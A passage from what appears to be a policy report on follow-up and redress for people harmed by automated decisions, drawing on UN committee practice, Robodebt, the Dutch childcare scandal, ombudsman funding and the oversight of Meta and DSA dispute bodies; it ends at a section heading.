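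At the same session, the committee also closed a case as satisfactory after Sweden gave a 13-month permit to a complainant facing deportation to Afghanistan. The complainant had not commented and may not have been content, and a temporary permit does not show that they could stay after it expired.

### What closing rules hide

The committee adopted its current rules on closing cases in 2019. In principle, it closes cases where implementation is satisfactory or partly satisfactory, keeps open those that need more dialogue, and suspends those where neither side has sent information for five years. It does not follow up on a suspended case unless one side writes again. The rules are understandable, since the committee lacks the staff to follow every case and can achieve more by concentrating on states that might still act.

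It also closes some cases in which the state has refused. The Turkmenistan case ended this way, with a note of unsatisfactory implementation. So did two Australian cases in March 2026. One was brought by a long-term resident whom Australia had deported to North Macedonia and who was still there. Closing a hopeless case saves work but can also spare the government further questions.

MENA Rights Group's *Joint submission to the Human Rights Committee*, from five organisations that work with victims, argues that the rules may reward the less diligent side. A state that never answers may eventually have its case suspended, leaving the complainant with nobody to write to. The organisations asked the committee to replace "suspension" with a category that records the state's lack of cooperation, and to grade every failure to reply. They also asked for an assessment at least once a year that explains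 each grade and lists the actions still needed.

The organisations represent complainants and so want cases kept open, but they are right about the missing reasons. The committee adopted new guidelines in late 2022, yet most grades in the report it published in 2025 were still letters without explanation. In two Swedish cases, the claims of people facing deportation were reviewed and rejected. The committee recorded satisfactory implementation for the family facing deportation to Albania, but in March 2026 it recorded partially unsatisfactory implementation for a woman and her daughter facing deportation to Zambia. There may be a good reason for the difference, but government officials and future complainants can't learn from it unless the committee explains it. ISHR, which supports human rights defenders at the UN, adds that people need to know the UN system and its website well just to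 follow the grades.

In a hypothetical example, an AI reviewer adopts the committee's 2019 rules and issues 100 adverse findings. Deployers carry out 40 in full and 20 in part, reply to 25 without acting, and neither reply to nor act on 15. The reviewer closes the 60 cases where deployers acted in full or in part, and suspends the 15 without a reply after five years. This leaves 25 cases on its open list, although 60 complainants lack a full remedy.

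| Figure the reviewer could publish | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open cases | Replied but did nothing | 25 |
| Compliance among findings that got a reply, counting partial remedies | 60 of 85 | 71% |
| Compliance among all findings, counting partial remedies | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Full compliance among all findings | 40 of 100 | 40% |

If the reviewer also closed ten outright refusals as unsatisfactory, the open list would shrink to 15, but 60 people would still lack a full remedy. Closing a case should therefore change only how much work the reviewer puts into it. The reviewer should keep every finding, however old, in the published totals under its actual outcome.

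### Laws that turn advice into a duty

Some countries have passed laws that set out what their officials should do with an international committee's finding. Without such a law, even a willing official may have no power to act. When the Ukrainian prisoner asked the foreign ministry about compensation and redress, he learned that Ukraine had no procedure for carrying out the committee's Views. The Supreme Court then refused to reopen his case because the Views were only recommendations.

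The residence permit rule in Sweden's Aliens Act solves this problem for deportation cases. The remedy is a specific document, a residence permit, which officials must grant unless they have exceptional grounds to refuse. A second provision, which Christner and colleagues reproduce, applies the same test when an international complaints body asks Sweden to suspend a deportation.

Christner and colleagues describe a consistent Swedish practice of granting permits after such findings, but the Albanian case shows how officials can avoid the rule. The family argued that the rule entitled them to a permit. The Migration Agency relied instead on provisions for re-examining a case, which let it weigh the claims again and reject them. The committee had asked only for a review, which probably made this easier. Such a rule should therefore apply whenever the reviewer upholds the complaint, and the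 reviewer should say what the outcome should be if it knows.

Sweden is also less cooperative about compensation. In a case about a fatal police shooting of a person with a psychosocial disability, it told the committee that it had no international obligation to compensate complainants. It did pay $380,000 to an Egyptian man who was abused after Sweden expelled him to Egypt, but the committee did not close his complaint, which dated from 2005, until March 2026.

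Under Colombia's Law 288 of 1996, representatives of the interior, foreign, justice and defence ministries have 45 days after a finding by the Human Rights Committee or the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to decide whether the state should pay compensation. If they approve, the two sides try to agree on an amount, and a court can set it if they cannot. Christner and colleagues cite the law as an example of how to make the committee's Views enforceable at home, but two cases in the committee's April 2025 report suggest otherwise.

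| Step | Two men who disappeared | Murdered trade unionist |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's Views | July 2015 | March 2020 |
| Ministers' decision | April 2018, against payment | December 2020, in favour; the family's side learned of it in May 2021 |
| Next step | Court challenge from July 2018, filed again in August 2023 | Request to a court in August 2022 to set the amount |
| Committee's grade for reparation, late 2024 | C | C |

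Even a favourable decision brought the trade unionist's family little. In court, the foreign ministry argued that the claim had nothing to do with its responsibilities and wanted three other ministries brought in. Two cases cannot show how the law usually works, and Colombia has probably paid other claimants without trouble, but these cases show two weaknesses in the process. Ministers from the government that lost the case decide whether to accept the finding, and when they accept it, nobody has yet set the sum to be paid.

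Since 2016, Georgia has allowed a person who has a finding from one of five UN committees to ask an ordinary court for compensation within six months. A mother and daughter had complained that Georgia failed to protect them from an abusive husband and father. They went to court that year, won compensation in December, and received the money after an appeal court upheld the award. Christner and colleagues describe this outcome, but one case does not show that Georgian courts always act as quickly.

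A scheme for AI complaints could combine the Swedish and Georgian rules. The deployer would have to carry out each remedy by its deadline unless it showed exceptional grounds for refusing. An independent person would judge those grounds and set any amount the reviewer had left open.

### A follow-up timetable for an AI deployer

Governments get 180 days to reply to the Human Rights Committee, but a city can correct an income figure within days. The timetable below suits a typical complaint about one decision. The reviewer should shorten it where delay does serious harm, for instance by having the city restore the tenant's payments within two days.

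| Time after the finding | Step | Proof or record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The reviewer issues numbered remedies, each with a deadline | The finding, with a reply form that has one box for each remedy |
| Day 7 | The deployer names the manager responsible and sends a plan for any remedy that will take longer than a month | Name, contact details and plan, copied to the complainant |
| Day 14 | The deployer pays, restores the service and corrects the record | Bank confirmation, new decision letter, extracts from the deployer's and the provider's records |
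| Day 21 | The reviewer asks the complainant whether each remedy arrived | A note of the answer, or of the attempts to get one |
| Day 30 | The reviewer grades each remedy | Published grade with a sentence of reasons |
| Day 45 | A senior manager explains anything still missing | Written explanation, open to the complainant's comments |
| Day 60 | The reviewer refers undelivered remedies to a regulator | Published date of referral |
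| Day 180 | The deployer reports on systemic remedies | Number of cases checked and changed; the reviewer tests a random sample |
| One year | The reviewer checks that the error has not returned | Repeat test on the current version of the system |

The CCPR Centre and its partners repeatedly found that governments had failed to decide which authority was responsible for a remedy. Naming one manager addresses this problem. The deployer of an AI system may also need the system's provider to act, so the plan should state what each will do. The CCPR Centre and its partners also wanted each government to send the committee an implementation plan with a time frame. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Implementing Human Rights Decisions* (2021) describes the organisation's earlier finding of an "implementation crisis" in the international systems and its 2013 follow-up report on the crucial role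 of structures inside each country.

A deployer's claim that it has delivered a remedy should not count as proof. *Identifying and assessing the implementation of human rights decisions* argues that monitoring bodies need an evidence-based public record and that assessment also relies on victims having a voice. For the tenant, the best evidence is a payment in her account and a record with the right income figure. For a systemic remedy, the reviewer can test the system on invented cases with known answers, including one that recreates the circumstances of the original error. The reviewer should repeat this test after a year, because a later update from the provider may bring the fault back.

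The complainant's answer about whether the remedy was delivered matters because people notice problems that don't appear in the documents, such as a second department ignoring a corrected decision. But complainants should not have a veto, since a few will withhold confirmation in the hope of more money. If the complainant does not answer, the reviewer should decide from the documents and record the remedy as unconfirmed, rather than treat silence as satisfaction.

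Grades need plain names, such as delivered, delivered late, partly delivered, not delivered, refused and unknown. Late delivery needs its own grade because English councils deliver about a fifth of their remedies late, and a simple compliance rate does not show this. The reviewer should also be able to lower a grade. The victims' organisations give the example of an investigation that earns a good mark when it opens and then achieves nothing. The AI equivalent is a promised audit that the deployer never finishes. Published grades should name the deployer but not the complainant, whose neighbours or employer might otherwise recognise the case.

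Following up on remedies takes staff, which the Human Rights Committee lacks. But if an ordinary check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 findings a year would take 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. Software can send the reminders. Systemic remedies take much longer to check, and the reviewer should charge the deployer for testing them.

Before referring a deployer to a regulator, the reviewer can meet with it once to discuss all the remedies it has not yet delivered. The Inter-American Court and Commission hold similar hearings, which usually last about two hours, and states often send officials from the ministries that have to act. Victims' organisations say these officials often make concrete commitments at the hearings. A meeting with an AI deployer should include the system's provider and someone who can authorise payments.

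The right regulator depends on the deployer and the remedy. If a bank doesn't pay an award, the reviewer should report this to the regulator that licenses the bank. If the deployer has refused to correct personal data in an EU country, the reviewer should help the complainant file with the data protection authority in the complainant's own name, because that authority has to answer the complainant. A market surveillance authority under the AI Act has no such duty, so the reviewer should complain to it only as an extra step, for example when the same fault keeps appearing in several deployers' cases.

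## Handling mass harm and large numbers of complaints

If an AI system cut one tenant's housing support because it took her income from the wrong source, it probably made the same error for everyone whose data came from that source. Software repeats a mistake until someone fixes it, whereas a clerk's mistakes vary from day to day. Each person's loss may be too small to pursue. A tenant who has lost €300 will not pay a lawyer €1,000 to get it back, and if thousands of others reason the same way, the city keeps a large sum it owes them.

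### Treating many cases as one

Suppose the fault affected 4,000 tenants and 60 of them complain to an independent reviewer. If the reviewer's staff record the suspected cause of every complaint, such as the data source or the version of the system, they will notice that the 60 share a cause. They can then decide once whether the city may use that source, and settle only the amounts separately. Grouping can hide an unusual case, so a tenant who lost her flat because of the cut should be able to ask for separate treatment.

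If the city disputes a question the complaints share, the reviewer can pick two or three typical complaints as test cases and put the rest on hold. Time limits then have to pause for everyone affected, including people who have not complained yet. The city may try to avoid a ruling by paying the test complainants in full, so the reviewer needs the power to decide the question even after a settlement.

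Putting cases on hold can also mean a long wait. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows that 157,990 complaints were waiting at the end of March 2026. The office could not move 92,956 of them forward because legal and regulatory questions were unresolved. Most of these concerned commission on car loans. A government bill introduced in May 2026 would give the financial regulator tools to deal with such mass events itself.

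A tenants' association could bring a representative complaint for all 4,000 tenants. If tenants have to opt in, most will not. An opt-out complaint includes people who have never heard of it, but it may bind some of them to a settlement they would have refused. Opt-out therefore suits small, uniform losses, and opt-in suits large individual ones. Since June 2023, EU law has required member states to let approved organisations sue companies on behalf of groups of consumers, including under the AI Act. These lawsuits would help rejected borrowers, but probably not tenants in a dispute with a city.

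An ombudsman who can open inquiries without a complaint needs some other reason to start one. A sudden jump in refusals, or a high rate of decisions reversed on appeal, would be a sensible trigger.

All these routes should end with the deployer reopening every affected decision. The city would correct every faulty case and write to the people affected. It should not wait for applications when its own records show who lost money. If the fault overpaid some tenants, the city should normally let them keep the money, because they did nothing wrong and may have spent it. Correcting all 4,000 files at an hour each would take 4,000 hours, while handling 4,000 separate complaints at six hours each would take 24,000.

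### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows the harm that can result when nobody reopens other affected cases. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax office records. If people did not supply fortnightly figures, the system filled the gaps with a fortnightly average of their yearly income.

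A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half while out of work. If her employer had listed her as employed all year, the system spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It then inferred that she had concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had correctly reported earning nothing. The department demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise.

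Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the department had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year but expected to handle about 783,000 in 2016-17. Much of the saving came from no longer asking employers for pay records, so people had to find their own, sometimes from several years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people. That is about A$2,000 each, a lot for someone on benefits but seldom enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

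The ombudsman's office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about the system in the five months to March 2017. The department had sent debt notices under the system to 126,571 people in 2016. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that only about three in every thousand people complained to the office. The complaints were still enough to prompt the ombudsman to investigate on his own initiative.

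The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix some of its problems. In April, Glenn reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made each decision. He noted that averaging overstated some debts. His eight recommendations included clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and a full evaluation before any expansion. But he did not question whether the department could lawfully use averages to establish debts, and the system then resumed.

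The department accepted all eight recommendations, and two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on them. The debts were still unlawful, even though this was an excellent result by the usual measure of an ombudsman's success. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke social security law.

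In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, explained part of the failure. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* quotes its finding that the departments involved "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office". They gave incomplete answers and withheld key documents. The ombudsman could have issued formal notices, with penalties for refusal, but his office only made requests and assumed that officials would answer honestly.

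The most important document was legal advice from 2014, which warned that averaging might be unlawful. The departments gave the ombudsman this advice along with newer advice, and the Royal Commission found that the departments falsely claimed the scheme had changed since 2014. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. The investigators did not refer the official for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

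The Royal Commission also blamed the ombudsman's office. The Canberra Times reports that the commission found the scheme's doubtful legality should have been obvious to Glenn, and that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". He could have recommended outside legal advice but did not.

Making the final recommendations binding would have changed almost nothing, because the department accepted them all and none required it to stop averaging. Binding tribunal rulings against averaging had not stopped the scheme either. A power to keep the January 2017 pause in force until the department produced sound legal advice would have been far more useful. The department would have had to show that the scheme was lawful, and it would have lost money by delaying instead of gaining it.

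Reforms since then have focused on evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that public servants have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, that the new tribunal publish first-instance social security decisions with wider implications, and that a body audit automated decisions for fairness and technical soundness. The duty to help took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The act that created the duty also lets the ombudsman search departments' records remotely.

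Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, objected during the bill's passage that the office still could not adjudicate complaints. The legal scholar Matthew Groves replied that the bill was one part of a wider set of reforms, including a new tribunal. Groves is right that tribunals can make binding decisions, but they also made them in Robodebt cases. Unless such decisions lead to action on similar cases, the objection still holds for everyone who doesn't appeal.

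According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the government paid most refunds in late 2020 and made further payments, similar to interest, in September 2022. The further payments came to about A$112 million. After the claimants' lawyers appealed against the first settlement, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026 as compensation for the harm.

About 125,000 people registered for the new robodebt settlement, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The average is A$3,800 each, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lets them choose between a fixed payment, made between October 2026 and March 2027, and an individual assessment, which means waiting until about mid-2028. Late registration closed in May 2026, and people who missed it get nothing from this settlement. There was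 some reason to ask people to register, because the government can calculate a refund from its own records but not a person's distress, though a fixed payment to everyone on file would have reached more people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents pay for childcare and claim part of the cost back from the tax administration as an allowance. From 2013 the administration used a risk model that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand, without being told why they had scored so high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

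The model selected which files officials reviewed, but a harsh rule caused much of the harm. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the administration often reclaimed the entire allowance, not just the disputed part. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros because of a missing signature or a small unpaid sum.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on one group of cases, titled *No power play but fair play* in translation. A fraud team had investigated a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of 232 families who used it. The parents got no clear explanation of what was wrong, and many waited far too long for answers to their objections. Van Zutphen called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. The report did not cover the risk model.

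An internal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had already written in March 2017 that the administration had acted wrongly in these cases and should compensate the parents. Her memo became public only in 2020. The first families received compensation in December 2019, more than two years after the ombudsman's report. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the wider affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

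If the ombudsman's recommendations had been binding, the 232 families would probably have got their money in 2017 or 2018. Unlike in Robodebt, the reviewer had identified a serious wrong and proposed a remedy, which the administration was able to put off. But the report did not cover tens of thousands of other parents. The country's highest administrative court also upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so the administration could have challenged any order to abandon it. An ombudsman required to ask who else had been treated the same way, and entitled to a complete answer, might have uncovered the wider problem years earlier.

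The Dutch government later offered recognised victims a standard payment of €30,000, with further compensation for those who had lost more. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. The flat payment brought quick relief but gave people with weak claims a reason to apply, and each application needed an assessment. Deployers can limit this problem by identifying victims from their own files before they announce a sum.

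### When complaining costs almost nothing

Reviewers are receiving more complaints even without a scandal. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest her office to people looking for help. Of these complaints, 2,249 were outside her mandate, often because they did not concern the EU administration. Complaints she rejected as inadmissible rose by 86%, and many came from people who had not first approached the institution concerned.

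However, complaints within her mandate also rose, from about 880 to 1,240 (calculated from the published percentages), and she opened 19% more inquiries. AI tools seem to bring her both people with real grievances and people whose complaints fall outside her mandate.

For the second group, it helped to stop registering complaints sent by email. From October 2025 the office instead replied with a link to an online form that guides people through the requirements. The share of complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two, though some people who dropped out may have had good complaints and disliked the form. *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the office has also appointed an AI officer and is testing AI for summarising long documents, but not for making decisions.

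England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025-26, 33% more than the year before, and complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%. The ombudsman attributes the increase to a gap between what residents expect from councils and what they get, and does not mention AI. AI may have contributed by making complaints easier to draft, but the figures do not show whether it did.

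AI also changes the complaints themselves. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026) reports that in a small sample at the Financial Ombudsman Service, up to a third of replies to the office's initial assessments appeared to be written largely by AI. Some cited invented laws or past decisions. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, which would take a caseworker almost seven hours to read at two minutes a page.

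Harris also points out that AI helps people who struggle with English or writing, which is a good reason not to ban its use in complaints. A reviewer can instead ask for a one-page summary of what went wrong and what the person wants, and tell complainants that they need not cite any law. If the reviewer does its own investigation, a long legal argument adds little.

### Charging professional representatives

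On 1 April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging claims companies and law firms £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. It credited £175 back if the complaint succeeded. Consumers who complain without a representative still pay nothing. The table uses figures from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*, which exclude the car loan cases. The last row is a rough calculation that applies each uphold rate to all the cases in its column.

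| | Represented, 2024/25 | Represented, 2025/26 | Direct, 2024/25 | Direct, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 85,230 | 7,117 | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Uphold rate | 25% | 37% (first nine months) | 35% | 30% (first nine months) |
| Abandoned | 19% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Still open in May 2026 | 2% | 38% | 1% | 26% |
| Implied upheld cases | about 21,300 | about 2,600 | about 54,800 | about 53,500 |

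Representatives brought 92% fewer cases, and the cases they did bring were better. The office concludes that the evidence does not suggest access to justice has fallen, because more people brought cases themselves and surveys found no fall in awareness or use of the service.

The last row gives reason for doubt, because implied successes among represented cases fell by nearly 19,000 and direct cases did not make up the difference. The real loss is probably smaller, since the published rates may leave out abandoned cases and many recent cases are still open. A wave of complaints about unaffordable lending in 2024/25 also inflated the starting point, and some firms may now settle earlier. Still, a higher uphold rate can mean that representatives have dropped hopeless cases, good but small ones, or both.

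Representatives told the office that they now drop low-value claims, and the fee does make these claims harder to profit from. Suppose a representative keeps 30% of any award. On a £500 claim, it earns £150 and pays a net fee of £75 if it wins, but pays £250 if it loses, so it needs a 77% chance of success to break even. On a £3,000 claim, it needs only 23%. The fee therefore discourages small claims as well as weak ones, and small claims are common where an AI system harms many people slightly.

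Supporters of the fee can point out that anyone with a £500 claim can complain for free and keep the whole award. This suits people confident enough to complain themselves, but representatives argue that some vulnerable people will not complain without help. Since April 2026 most representatives have paid the fee only when a case closes, and a £2,000 annual allowance has replaced the ten free cases. These changes ease representatives' cash flow, but they still risk losing the fee.

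An AI complaint scheme could charge professional representatives too, but it should refund the whole fee when a complaint succeeds, exempt charities and unions, and charge once for a group of cases with the same cause. It should also publish the number of upheld complaints by size of award, which would show whether small claims are disappearing.

### What happens when the money runs out

The UN treaty bodies show what happens when a reviewer's budget does not keep up with its workload. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint paper from human rights organisations, reports that the UN's cash crisis forced them to cancel some sessions and shorten others in 2025. Committees also cancelled or postponed country visits. Civil society participation in the Human Rights Committee's sessions fell from 220 people in 2024 to 94 in 2025.

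Part of the problem is the formula the UN uses to calculate the committees' budgets. For individual complaints, it allows 1.3 hours of meeting time per registered case but leaves out the work staff do before registration, which averages 6.8 hours per complaint. Member states have also repeatedly refused to provide the full amount the formula produces, and recently cut 18 of the posts that support the committees, or 16%. A body that reviews complaints about AI would have the same problem if its funding depended on the number of cases it accepted, as AI tools increased the number of complaints it had to reject.

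The Human Rights Committee's own account is as bleak as that of the signatories, who campaign for more funding. At the session that ended in March 2026, its rapporteur reported that the committee had gone from three meetings to two in the reporting period, with less time at each. According to UN Geneva, the rapporteur warned that no further changes to the committee's working methods could compensate, and that if the funding did not improve, it would be "unable to fully discharge its mandate". People facing deportation would then wait longer for an answer, and governments that ignore the committee would hear from it less often.

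### Who should pay

The funding source determines what happens when complaints rise.

| Source | When complaints rise | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | Income stays the same until the government changes it | Cuts, or pressure from a government that is itself the subject of complaints | Complaints about public bodies |
| Levy on all deployers | Income stays the same until the next levy | Careful deployers pay for careless ones | Intake, inquiries, technical staff |
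| Fee for each case | Income rises with the caseload | Deployers settle weak complaints to avoid the fee; income falls when cases do | Investigating individual complaints |

The Financial Ombudsman Service is funded by a levy and case fees. In 2025/26 the average resolved case cost it £1,175, while a firm normally paid a case fee of £650. The average cost rose from £1,029 the year before, mainly because the office resolved far fewer cases than planned. An office funded only by fees would have had to cut staff or raise its fees.

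Representatives can also exploit a firm's incentive to settle small claims to avoid the ombudsman's fee. Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman* quotes the British government describing concerns that representatives "weaponise" the fees in this way. The ombudsman now charges the firm £475 instead of £650 when a represented complaint fails, which reduces the incentive but does not remove it (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025).

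Private deployers of AI should fund the complaints scheme's fixed costs through a levy and its investigations through case fees. The state should fund the handling of complaints about public bodies, with a budget based on the number of complaints received, not accepted. Either way, the scheme needs a reserve, because a mass failure can bring in several years' worth of cases within weeks.

Mass failures also need their own fee structure. At £650 a case, 4,000 identical complaints would cost a deployer £2.6 million, even though the reviewer would have to answer the main question only once. A small company might go bankrupt before paying any compensation. The reviewer could instead charge the full cost of investigating the common fault, plus a small fee for each further case. It could waive the small fee for every case the deployer finds and corrects itself, so that the deployer pays less by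 searching its own files than by waiting for complaints.

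## Judging the bodies that now oversee AI and platform companies

Social media platforms use AI systems to remove posts and suspend accounts, and outside bodies already review some of those decisions. Meta has its Oversight Board, and the EU's Digital Services Act has created a network of dispute settlement bodies. The OECD's National Contact Points hear complaints about multinational companies of every kind.

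The record of ombudsmen and UN committees suggests seven questions to ask about each body that oversees AI and platform companies: who may complain to it, who funds it, what information it can see, whether its findings are binding, how specific its remedies are, whether anyone publishes follow-up, and what happens when a company refuses to comply.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018 after years of criticism over hate speech and wrongly removed posts. The Board has about 20 members from around the world. Someone who disagrees with Meta's final decision on a Facebook, Instagram or Threads post can appeal to the Board for free, but the Board chooses which appeals to hear.

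The Oversight Board decides very few of the appeals it receives. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), it received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, the Board issued only a short summary decision, which it uses when Meta has already admitted its mistake. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada and 3% from Sub-Saharan Africa. For almost everyone who appeals, the Board is not a working complaint channel. It is more like a supreme court that picks cases in order to comment on the rules.

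An Oversight Board decision usually has two parts, a ruling on individual posts and recommendations about Meta's rules. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove two deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Meta had left the councillor's video up although, in the Board's view, it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta must take such posts down because it promised in the Board's charter to carry out decisions on individual posts. The Board also made nine recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can reject.

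The Board's decisions are binding in a weaker sense than a court judgment because the obligation comes from a charter that Meta agreed to, not from legislation. The remedy is limited to removing or restoring the post, and the councillor gets no compensation for what people believed in the meantime. Until recently, the Board also could not help people who had lost a whole account. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the Board issued its first ruling on disabled accounts in June 2026 and called for a fair appeals process.

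### How much of the Board's advice Meta follows

The Oversight Board reports in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The August 2025 status table in the Board's annual report gives a different impression. The Board's own data team judged the status of each recommendation, and the percentages below are calculated from the team's counts.

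| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Board's 75% figure depends on counting all of the first four rows, including work that Meta has not finished and work that outsiders cannot check. Outsiders can confirm that Meta has fully implemented about one recommendation in five, or about one in three if partial implementation is included. The number of recommendations confirmed as fully implemented had risen by 15 since the previous annual report, so the share may keep growing as Meta has more time to act on older recommendations.

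According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. Meta's totals are also hard to compare with the Board's because Meta tracks some similar recommendations together, in one case reporting on three under a single heading.

The Board's advice, when Meta follows it, can reach far more people than its rulings. Meta keeps a bank of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and software removes every new copy. In 2022 the Board found that a cartoon about police violence in Colombia had been added to the bank by mistake, so the software was repeating one reviewer's error. Restoring that cartoon alone would have helped one user, but Meta has since set up a team to manage the bank and a tool that detects when the bank is causing many acceptable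 posts to be removed.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for information. A whistleblower revealed that Meta ran extra checks before removing posts by high-profile users, and only then did the Board examine the programme. Meta has also not published the data the Board requested on how accurately the company enforces its rules on violence. The Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

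The Oversight Board's money is better protected. Meta pays into a trust and cannot take back what it has committed, so it cannot punish the Board for a decision by withdrawing that money. But Meta decides whether to renew the funding. In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, and the Board did not disclose the sum, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). A founding member acknowledges in Just Security that Meta chose many of the first members and that the Board needs more people from outside North America and Europe. The Board now recruits its own members.

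### Complaints and disputes under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People can challenge the removal of a post, the suspension of an account, or a refusal to remove something they reported. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and it may not use software alone to decide complaints.

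Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through this internal stage since the act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested reporting, complaints and dispute settlement at very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its report *Rights Without Reach* (2025) describes "serious deficiencies" in how the platforms put the rules into practice.

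Article 21 also lets a user, or anyone who reported a post, take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The platform must engage in good faith, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind either side, and both can still go to court. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies.

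Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, checks whether Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest applied their own rules correctly. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It had decided 10,285 of them by the end of that period, taking 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
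|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

When the centre's staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Including default decisions would have raised that rate to 88%. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in 66% of the cases where it needed the platform to supply removed content, it decided without the information for a full review, nearly always for the user. Rates that include such decisions largely measure how often platforms fail to respond.

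The 59% is not the platforms' error rate either, because complainants choose which decisions to challenge. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed, mostly about hate speech, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time.

### When the platform keeps the file

People who have lost an account fare worst. *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* ("TikTok cooperates, Meta stonewalls"), an article in the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung, points out that self-employed people can lose their whole business along with their account. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of those it decided. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of these cases, well below its average, so many of the people who won by default because the platform did not supply the content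 might have lost a proper review.

Platforms sometimes tell the centre that they cannot find the content, or that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21. In October 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data" and that YouTube had its own appeals system, according to Black Belt News Network. By then, the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes.

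The privacy objection was fair, because these files can contain messages, photographs and the names of other people. It was also solvable, since YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement and the first content arrived. A regulator could have required a standard agreement before the scheme opened. YouTube's other reason, that it has its own appeals, is much weaker, since Article 21 is meant for people who distrust the platform's answer.

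A default decision is still better than letting a company win by not responding, but it works properly only if the company then has to act on it. English councils must show their ombudsman that they have delivered a remedy, whereas a platform can lose by default and leave the user's account closed.

### How often platforms carry out the decisions

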